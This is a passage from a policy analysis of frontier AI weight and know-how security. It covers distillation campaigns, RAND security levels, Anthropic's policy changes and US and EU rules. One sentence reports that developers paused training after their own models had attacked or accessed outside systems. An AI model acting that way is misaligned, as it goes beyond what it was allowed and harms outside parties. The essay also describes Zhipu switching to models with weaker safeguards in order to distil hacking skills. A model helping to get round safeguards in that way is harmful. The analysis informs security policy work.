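A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers also make genuine innovations. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but says they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

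Some of the sceptical judgements about distillation predate the largest campaigns. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicted, from figures Anthropic published in February, that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot's use was much greater, at 3.4 million exchanges, but by July DeepSeek was sending more than that every four days.

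The difference in computing power gives some support to the official's view. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The Chinese developers must be making up for that somehow, and distillation is a cheap way to do it. Distillation probably explains much of why Chinese models follow American ones so closely, but not all of it, because a developer also needs a good base model and the chips to train it. The clearest test would be to cut off Chinese developers' access to American models and see how far they fell behind, but nobody has managed to do that.

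A distiller gets a different and usually weaker model, good at the skills it chose to copy, while a thief who takes the weights has the whole model as soon as the copying ends. Distillation also depends on continued access. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice. That may take a while, since *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the defences as at an early stage.

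Stealing the weights would solve the access problem. A stolen model is ideal for distillation because the developer can't close the thief's accounts or hide the model's reasoning, and only the thief's supply of chips limits how much it can query the model. A state could therefore steal a model once and let several of its companies distil it.

For misuse, distilling a model from its outputs is closer in effect to stealing its weights, and securing the weights does not prevent it. Anthropic reports that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. It also found that such a model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either.

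### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security levels to cover them, with help from 20 experts, most of whom work in security. They list 44 ways to steal insights, including all 38 from the earlier report on weights. The six new ones include drawing information out of staff in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

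Insights are harder to confine than weights, mostly because they are small and many people need them. RAND's SL4 limit on outgoing data would stretch the theft of a large model over years, but a page of text explaining how to train a better one would leave in under a second. Know-how is also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so there is no single place to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the idea behind the transformer, the design most language models use, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

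The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, but they worried most about attacks that work through people. In 2024, according to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

RAND's main remedy is to divide the know-how into compartments so that few people understand the whole. The measures below are in addition to those for protecting weights at the same level.

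| Level | Examples of added measures for insights |
|---|---|
| 2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Formal compartments with their own access lists and code words; labelled documents; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Isolated networks; encryption that separates compartments; false information planted to trace leaks; strict travel rules; review of publications |
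| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment; no remote work; living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require without recommending one. They think a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. That would be less burdensome than level 4 for both, because rules protecting weights can apply to a small group, while rules protecting insights affect nearly everyone who does research. Some experts wanted strong protection and others stressed its expense, but neither group generally denied the threat or the expense.

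Know-how may be worth more than weights to a state with its own AI industry. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated, while a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had learned the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a training method, and only chips and enough skill to run a stolen model.

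There are still two reasons to guard the weights. They can reveal some of the methods behind a model, so protecting them also protects a little of the know-how. More importantly, RAND's distinction between using AI and being able to build it no longer holds once a model can do AI research, because a state that stole the model could use it to find new methods, including ones the developer has not found. Most independent plans call for protection by the time models can do this research, so a leak of today's know-how is a weak argument against them.

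### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best open-weight one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

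Other measures give a longer delay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For cybersecurity, Barry found a delay of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, because benchmarks go out of date. But they think the newest open models can do much of the coding work that companies pay Anthropic for.

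By these figures, a model stolen on its release day would stay ahead of free alternatives for about three to seven months, and one stolen three months before release would stay ahead for six to ten. That lead could shrink, because Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this seems unlikely because Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

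The objection is therefore strong for released models. Since the best open-weight model is Chinese, the American lead over China in public models is only about three months by Raschka's measure. In the break-even example with a 15 percent slowdown, a three-month lead would double the necessary cut in the risk of theft, from 30 to 60 percentage points. By that calculation, a company would struggle to justify SL5 for a chatbot unless it was mainly worried about a skill such as hacking, where the gap is wider.

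### Blocked routes and unreleased models

Making one route harder can also push attackers toward another. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it makes distillation harder. It describes a similar shift on a smaller scale at Zhipu, which tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but got poor results because of Anthropic's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

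This shows that a determined company looks for the easiest target, but Zhipu only switched from one model it could query to others. Stealing weights is probably a job for an intelligence service and carries much higher political risk. Better defences against distillation will probably increase demand for stolen weights, though there is no public evidence of this yet. If American developers follow the agencies' advice on distillation but leave their weights at SL3, they will still be exposed to theft, which is the faster way to obtain their models' capabilities.

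Outsiders cannot distil a model whose answers they never see. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Open-weight developers may eventually match an unreleased model, but only through their own research. The Raschka figures understate how long that takes because they are measured from a public release.

A model's abilities can leak even if its developer keeps it private. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had it for about two weeks and could have saved its answers. A developer that uses an internal model to train its public one also passes some of the internal model's abilities to anyone who distils the public model. But outsiders can get only some of an internal model's abilities from outputs, while a thief with the weights gets all of them. A rival therefore gains most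 from theft when the model is good enough to speed up AI research and its developer has not released it.

### Secrecy, scrutiny and power

Another objection to strong security is that it could leave a few companies in control of the most powerful AI, with little outside scrutiny. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares the situation to the time when one company tried to control access to the web. He points to a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and to farmers in East Africa whose phones can diagnose crop disease without a signal. They own their tools rather than rent them.

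These are good reasons to oppose a ban on open-weight models, which Washington considered and rejected in the summer of 2026. They are less relevant to whether a company should guard its own best model, because neither project depends on a leading developer's weights. A government that stole those weights would probably keep its copy secret, so the theft would not give the public more power either.

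The worry about scrutiny is harder to answer, because some research requires close access to the weights, and a site with few authorised people will admit few critics. In principle, a company can still let outsiders examine a model without letting them copy it. Testers can query it through a restricted interface, and auditors can visit a secure site.

Protecting know-how reduces scrutiny more than protecting weights does. At level 4, RAND's measures include reviews of what staff publish and rules on what they post on social media. Compartmentalizing information also makes it harder for an employee to notice that a project as a whole has become dangerous. RAND includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but that helps only if someone knows enough to report a problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on how widely insights should spread, calling the question "highly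 contested". *AI 2040* would avoid most of these restrictions by publishing the know-how and guarding only the weights, though it relies on a treaty to make that safe.

The case for protecting weights is strongest for models that a company doesn't release, which are also the models outsiders know least about. If a company protects an unreleased research model at SL5, a small group of people will have a capability that nobody else can copy and hardly anyone can inspect. Leaving the weights easy to steal would not fix this, because it would inform foreign intelligence services about the model but not the public. A developer that wants to be trusted with such a model should at least disclose that it exists, publish its test results and let outside testers examine it on site.

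## Why developers aim lower than independent planners

Competition is probably the main reason developers aim lower than independent planners, but public evidence cannot fully separate it from another reason, that a developer would suffer only part of the damage from a theft. If competition is the obstacle, developers should be willing to accept stricter rules that apply to everyone, but if they aim low because other people would suffer most of the harm, they will try to avoid those rules too.

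Developers take the threat seriously, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to stop it. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack, Amodei wrote that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". Both companies have also hired from US intelligence to counter state espionage, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

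### Competition

A developer that slows down alone falls behind those that don't. If this is the main reason developers aim lower than independent planners, we would expect them to promise measures that barely slow them down, and to make any that slow them more conditional on what other developers do. We would also expect them to slow down more readily when their rivals are slowing too.

Anthropic's promises fit this well. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) unilaterally committed the company to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. It left limits on the pace of AI progress to coordination between companies, which it said would need government support because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Evaluators take up staff time but barely slow research, whereas a limit on pace slows it by definition.

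Competition has also gained weight in each major rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic will now delay development for safety if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. GovAI points out that this reverses the old policy, which began with strong protection and allowed Anthropic to lower it if competitors were careless. The new policy begins with weaker protection and raises it if competitors are careful or far behind. The first version, in 2023, allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

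These terms are some evidence that competition is the larger obstacle, because a company that thought SL4 was impossible would have little reason to promise to wait for it whenever it had a lead. But the evidence is weak, because Anthropic risked little by making the promise. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the terms apply, and the employee who led the rewrite thought the terms had little upside or downside and mainly signalled the company's intentions.

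Anthropic's promise to delay when in the lead is also flawed because it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic discovers that a state has stolen the model, the lead is gone and the company no longer has to wait for better security.

Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing a collective action problem, which implies that every developer would be better off if all slowed down. The employee disagreed, at least about early 2026, and thought some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause as a chance to overtake them. If that is right, those companies would not join even a well-designed voluntary agreement.

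The same employee predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining, so a developer can slow down a little by itself. But Anthropic may have chosen a time when a delay would lose it little ground to competitors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much in the autumn, and that better defences against distillation were making Chinese companies fall behind. The summer pauses also fit this explanation. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

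Competition can also push companies towards better safety. Amodei describes recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. This probably works badly for protection against states, because applicants cannot see how well a company guards its weights, but they would notice escorts and a ban on phones, and many would dislike them.

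Amodei's other reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a good argument for strong security, because a developer that races such a state and then loses its weights to it has helped the state it wanted to beat. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the case for racing with an 80 percent chance that AI goes well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If theft also reduces the chance to 60 percent, and there is an even chance of theft, the figure for Anthropic falls to 70 percent, which halves the benefit of having a careful company in front.

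### Feasibility

RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible is a good explanation for why no developer promises it, but it does not explain why none promises SL4. If feasibility were the main obstacle, we would expect developers to commit to SL4 but not SL5.

Even governments struggle to stop a determined state from stealing secrets. Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and moving on from there. They also took about 22 million personnel records from the US government, including details from security clearance forms that a spy could use for blackmail. AI companies also depend on many suppliers and have less counterintelligence experience than the Pentagon.

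People who call state-proof security infeasible often mean that it is infeasible at the current speed. The employee who led Anthropic's rewrite saw only two ways to achieve it within about two years. Anthropic could pause development, perhaps for years, or it could prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by deploying models only in very limited settings. Either is possible, but the objection is that Anthropic would fall behind. Rosen similarly warns in Mehta's report that isolated systems, tighter supply chains and restricted staff access could slow model development. The feasibility objection to SL4 is therefore mostly about competition. For SL5, feasibility is a separate obstacle, because even a company without competitors would have to wait for suitable chips and buildings.

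A requirement that a company cannot meet may also distort its judgement. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it declared that a model had passed the research threshold. GovAI describes this as a perverse incentive not to declare it. The employee reported feeling enormous pressure to find that models were below the threshold, though they did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, when doing so no longer forced it to stop. This gives some support to the new approach. Giving the decision to outsiders would also have reduced the pressure, without requiring Anthropic to drop its security promise.

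### Who bears the harm

A developer pays for all of its security against theft but gets only part of the benefit, because some of the harm from a theft is an externality, meaning it falls on other people.

Suppose a company could spend $1 billion a year, close to the rough estimate for SL4, on measures that lower the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost sales and cost other people $18 billion through cyberattacks and other misuse of the stolen model. All of these numbers except the $1 billion are invented.

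| | Loss from a theft | Expected saving (20 percent of the loss) | Saving minus the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Company and everyone else | $20 billion | $4 billion | +$3 billion |

A company that considers only its own losses will not buy the security, even though the world as a whole would be $3 billion better off if it did. The example has no competitors, so a monopoly would make the same choice. A company that cares somewhat about other people may also decline, because the spending is worthwhile to it only if it gives their losses at least a sixth of the weight it gives its own.

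A company probably bears the smallest share of the damage when the thief is a state. A criminal who publishes the weights lets the company's customers get the model for free, but an intelligence service that runs the model in secret costs the company few sales, and investors may never hear of the theft. If this externality explains why developers aim lower, they should protect weights well against criminals and corporate spies and less well against states. Anthropic draws roughly this line for ASL-3. But a company would draw the same line if it just dealt with the easier attackers first, so ASL-3 doesn't show whether the reason is externality or feasibility.

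In early 2024, a former member of Anthropic's security team predicted that companies' own incentives might be enough to get them to SL3, and some of them perhaps to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5. Nearly three years later, reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

The externality does not explain everything Anthropic has done. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and the November delay is an example that outsiders can see. A company that cared only about its own losses would have had much less reason to delay when no theft had occurred and no customer was complaining. Both companies also paused training in the summer after their own models had attacked or accessed outside systems. Those incidents were public and embarrassing, so the companies suffered some of the damage themselves,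 whereas a secret theft would put far less pressure on them.

### Timing

The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Someone who trusts Anthropic's estimate might reasonably spend money on protection that would be ready sooner than SL5.

The better choice depends on how likely the later dates are. Suppose ordinary hardening would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points no matter when the critical models arrive, while the same money spent on SL5 would cut it by 40 points, but only if they arrive after 2029. SL5 is then the better investment if the chance of arrival after 2029 is more than 25 percent. A developer that takes METR's simple forecast of 2032 seriously should probably pay for both.

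Developers will also keep building critical models after the first one. If AI automates research in 2027, the models of 2029 will be far more capable, and a state will want those too. Security that comes too late for the first critical model could still protect later ones.

The possibility that SL5 will come too late matters for what a developer should do now, but it is a poor excuse for having put off the work. Each year of delay makes that outcome more likely, and so strengthens the argument for delaying again.

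### Authors and signatories

Developers, unlike independent planners, have to pay for SL5, recruit people willing to work under it and explain to customers why a model is late. Critics will also hold developers to whatever they promise. One critic who accused Anthropic of failing to meet its ASL-3 standard said explicitly that the complaint was about the company not doing what it had promised, rather than about the defences themselves. A company that makes no precise promise avoids this kind of criticism, even if its security is worse.

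The employee who led Anthropic's rewrite helped design the general idea behind such policies in 2023, before joining the company. They already thought that a company could not protect its weights from states if transformative AI came very soon, but they considered it useful to agree that such protection was desirable. They also counted on companies to object to any unachievable demands. Anthropic adopted the idea, and its 2025 policy required protection against states before the company knew how to provide it.

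Fear of written promises does not fully explain why developers aim lower, because Anthropic also left out promises within its control. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals. Keeping either commitment would not depend on what a foreign intelligence service can do. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for safety and decides for itself what counts as one. Some flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what SL4 will require in two years, but that uncertainty does not justify leaving out a budget.

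Planners who wouldn't have to pay for security don't always demand a high level of it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, ask only for about SL3.

Part of the gap comes from different beliefs about AI. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate with China. Amodei considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. They could therefore disagree about whether to adopt SL5 even if they agreed on how much it would slow research. If it slowed research by a quarter, Lifland might count much of that as a benefit, while Amodei, who wants a slower pace but not a halt, would worry about losing the lead.

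Developers also know more about their own systems, so their doubts deserve serious attention. But Anthropic has kept its estimates of cost and lost productivity private, so outsiders cannot tell how much that knowledge and its commercial interests each influenced its lower aim.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved unspecified resources from its isolated-network project to ordinary security hardening. It also postponed the project's first phase, an inventory of components, by four and a half months.

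On a favourable reading, this was sound prioritisation. Attackers, including states, take the easiest way in, even if that is just a stolen password. Anthropic's known failures in 2026 mostly involved outside vendors and wrong settings, which an isolated research network might not have prevented. The company doubted that isolation would be feasible in time, but it continued the project and finished it by the new deadline. In February, the employee who led the rewrite had already worried that a focus on protecting weights had led Anthropic to neglect less glamorous security work, so the company did not invent the argument in May to excuse a missed deadline.

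On an unfavourable reading, Anthropic gave up work on defending against states as soon as it competed with something else. Anthropic had warned in April that it might lower the project's priority "depending on what we determine in Phase 1". It then did so ten days before that phase was due, without the cost estimates meant to inform the decision. An inventory for a very small prototype probably needed few people, so postponing it may not have freed up much staff time. When the company resumed work, it left out most of the physical security.

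Anthropic's shortage of resources was partly its own choice. By September it had reassigned pretraining researchers as well as the 150 or so product engineers, according to Axios, and each reassigned team had security criteria to meet. Anthropic could presumably have moved some of these people in May and continued with both projects.

The favourable reading, based on timing, better explains how Anthropic divided its security resources. Basic hardening helps against every attacker, so Anthropic can justify putting it before isolation. But timing cannot justify putting product features before both, which is why Anthropic had to choose between them. The unfavourable reading, based on competition and externality, more likely explains that priority, and the May decision fits competition and externality equally well.

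The matter would be easier to settle if we knew how many people or how much money the company moved, and whether the hardening went faster as a result. The public deadline for the hardening did not change, but the amount of work grew in October, so the work may still have sped up.

### What would separate the explanations

The public record rules out some simple versions of these explanations. Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can sometimes slow down alone despite competition, and RAND's doubts about SL5 cannot explain why nobody promises SL4. Distinguishing between the remaining explanations would take evidence that does not exist yet or that companies keep private.

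| Explanations to separate | Evidence that would help | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and externality | Whether developers support a binding rule that makes all of them pay for SL4 | Anthropic recommends about SL4 to the industry, but a recommendation costs it nothing |
| Competition and feasibility | Whether a developer reaches SL4 once its rivals have to do the same | No known case |
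| Externality and feasibility | Whether a developer reaches SL4 if somebody else pays | No known case |
| Timing and low overall priority | Whether total spending on security rises when long-term projects lose resources | Anthropic moved staff to security later in 2026; no budget is public |
| Caution about promises and weak security | Whether auditors with full access find better protection than the written plan requires | RAND had no access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to the company |

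Anthropic could provide some of this evidence by publishing how much its prototype slowed research. If security against states slows research by 5 percent, competition is a weak reason to do without it, and externality is the more likely explanation. At 40 percent, a company that adopted it alone would probably lose its place at the frontier, which would make Anthropic's account of its own motives much more convincing.

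## Government help, legal duties and joint commitments

A government can pay for protection that developers won't buy on their own, a law can require all of them to buy it, or developers can agree among themselves to buy it. By early December 2026, the US government had offered little public help with weight security. No US state law or European rule explicitly required protection against capable nation-states, and the leading developers had not committed to a common level of security.

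### A national sprint to SL5

Under Nevo's proposal for IFP, the White House would coordinate two to three years of work in five areas by the defence, intelligence, commerce, energy and science agencies. The government would pay for most of it.

| Area | Main proposals | Agencies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audits of the code AI companies depend on; tools that replace insecure code or prove that code works correctly | NSA, CISA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA |
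| Hardware | Release of government technology against tampering; research on secure chips; a map of the supply chain | DARPA, National Science Foundation, Department of Commerce |
| People | Screening methods; stricter control of access to weights; a procedure for staff who receive threats | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Buildings | A feasibility study, small pilot sites, then full-scale SL5 data centres | Departments of Defense and Energy |
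| Security operations | Attacks by government teams every quarter; reports on foreign threats; faster clearances | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

The security operations would be the hardest part for a company to replace. To test a developer, government teams would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and log in with an insider's credentials, and the developer would have to fix critical flaws quickly. A claim of 80 percent protection would require 14 such attacks. At four exercises a year, these would take three and a half years, and the developer's systems would change many times in that period. No exercise would match the scale of a state's top-priority operation, so a good record would be better evidence for SL4 than for SL5.

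The agencies may also hold back their best methods, because if the NSA uses a zero-day in an exercise, the developer will patch the flaw and the agency may lose a way into foreign systems. Nevo acknowledges that the government has already withheld some anti-tampering technology because it was sensitive.

Intelligence agencies can learn of a planned theft by watching those planning it, which companies cannot do. But a classified warning is useful only if someone at the company has the clearance to read it and the authority to act on it. Nevo therefore wants faster clearances for key staff. He also thinks better staff screening may require changes to employment law, and points to the nuclear industry as a precedent.

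The pilot sites would test equipment and run models for government clients. They could also host a model if its developer discovered after training that it needed SL5 protection. This would be a useful emergency option, but a state could already have stolen the weights during training at SL3.

Public money would not remove the main obstacle, which is that strict security slows research. The leading developers can probably afford SL4, and researchers in a free government building would still have to wait for escorts and code approvals. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require companies to use the new tools, reward them for it or let them choose. If companies can choose, a developer that moves into such a building will fall behind one that doesn't. The case for public spending is therefore strongest for research, realistic test attacks and intelligence, which companies cannot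 simply buy.

### What Washington has done

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. Such standards could also help developers, but the plan did not require companies to protect their own research to that standard.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). Its main new measures are classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a voluntary government review of models before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), but neither is meant to prevent such theft. Companies may give the government 30 days for the review, and the order requires no licence or permit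 (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

Testing what a model can do does not measure how well its developer guards the weights, which are worth stealing long before the 30 days begin. The government might also check security, but outsiders cannot tell. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies take part.

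The NSA has more influence in private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied.

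A pause limits how much more there is to steal, but does not protect results already on the companies' servers. An informal request to pause is also weak, because a company that complies cannot be sure that its competitors have. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack leading models in tests, so it would be the obvious candidate to test weight security too. There is no public evidence that it has run anything like Nevo's quarterly exercises.

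The government's most visible help has been information. The September advisory gave developers practical advice, but about distillation rather than the theft of weights (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. So far, Washington has mostly left the decision to the companies.

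### What the laws require

A law can require competing developers to each pay for their own security. It can also give officials access to information that companies would rather keep private. Existing laws do more to provide this access than to require spending on security.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a required security level, so a company could comply by promising SL2 and providing it. Because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

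SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and ran it in secret, the developer might never have to report the theft under this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill legislators passed in 2025 mentioned sophisticated attackers, but the state later brought the law much closer to California's.

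Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could catch a company that does not follow its own framework. But if auditors only check compliance with that framework, a company with a weak one will pass. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three state laws as transparency measures. He thought the evidence they produced could later help legislators write stricter rules.

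The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and put suitable measures in place. A draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version does not name a level, but the attackers it lists are roughly those SL3 is meant to stop.

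Signatories must also include any other attackers they expect, given what their models can do. Anthropic has written that model weights attract "sophisticated state actors", so it would have trouble arguing that it does not expect them. A determined regulator might use this clause to demand protection against states, though the code does not specify how much.

| Rule | Attacker or level named | Could a weak plan comply? |
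|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Internal or external parties"; no level | Yes, even at SL2 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No level | Yes, if the company publishes and follows it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No level | Probably, though outside auditors will examine the company from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers; no level | Probably not below about SL3; unclear for a plan that leaves out states |

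Congress could create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, as a bipartisan draft from June proposes (Pillsbury 2026). The override would do little direct harm to weight security, because the state laws require so little of it, but it could remove some of the reporting that outsiders rely on.

### What developers propose for everyone

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 security for models that can automate AI research. They have no shared deadline, no way to check each other and no penalty for a company that falls short.

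Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, accepting some outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor and a committee of the board. None of the reported terms covers theft of weights. The companies could add this fairly easily, since they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the same auditors could check weight security. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

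In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed binding rules to governments in June. They would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The security terms would require such a developer to:

- run a security programme for its whole development environment, "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise"
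- describe the programme publicly in general terms, and give a government agency the details on request
- test its defences regularly, and tell the agency what kinds of flaws it found and whether it has fixed them
- report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not anyone has been hurt

The reporting rule would close the gap in SB 53, at least for thefts the developer notices. Government access to test results would also be an improvement, because outsiders now depend on redacted reports. Anthropic would support trials of government-run tests "as the field matures".

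The framework doesn't name SL4 or any other level. For a model that automates research, a strict agency could read "scaled to the consequences" as SL4, while a developer could read it as SL3. Four months earlier, Anthropic had recommended roughly SL4 security to its competitors, so it could have asked governments to require it. If support for a binding SL4 rule tests whether competition is holding a developer back, Anthropic only partly passes.

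The proposed penalties do even less for weight security. Anthropic proposes fines for companies that skip evaluations, fail to publish a framework, fail to report incidents or make false statements. It also suggests letting the agency block new models after certain violations, but poor weight security is not one of them. An evaluator would have to conclude that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. That test fits misuse by customers better than theft of a model the company uses only internally. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in November, none of which explicitly covers weight security.

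Developers can also share the technical work. The SL5 Task Force brings together AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and government representatives. The Institute for Security and Technology expects it to produce prototypes and proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. A chip maker may refuse to redesign a product for one customer but agree if several large customers want the same features. Such cooperation makes protection cheaper and quicker to adopt, though adoption is voluntary.

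### Why a binding rule costs each developer less

If SL4 slows research by 15 percent, a company with a three-month lead over its domestic competitor would lose more than half of that lead within a year by adopting SL4 alone. It would keep the whole lead if a law made the competitor adopt SL4 too. The law would also make the leader's security more valuable, because a state could no longer steal a nearly equivalent model from the competitor.

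Both companies still lose ground to foreign rivals, which the law does not cover. But a company can absorb a modest slowdown more easily with an eight-month lead over China than with a three-month lead over a domestic competitor. An American law therefore makes SL4 much easier to justify, though it may not be enough if the slowdown is severe.

A voluntary agreement could work the same way if everyone kept it. But a company that switched off a data limit would work faster than its competitors, who might never find out. Suppose skipping SL4 saves a company $1 billion a year, and inspectors catch half of the companies that skip it. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable, even before counting the value of faster research. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the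 AI Act, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. An order to stop deploying new models would probably deter a company more than either fine.

Amodei now agrees that promises are not enough. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." They found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his first essay on slowing down. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want independent testing and a US-led body, but disagree about Washington's role.

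### State control, small companies and outdated rules

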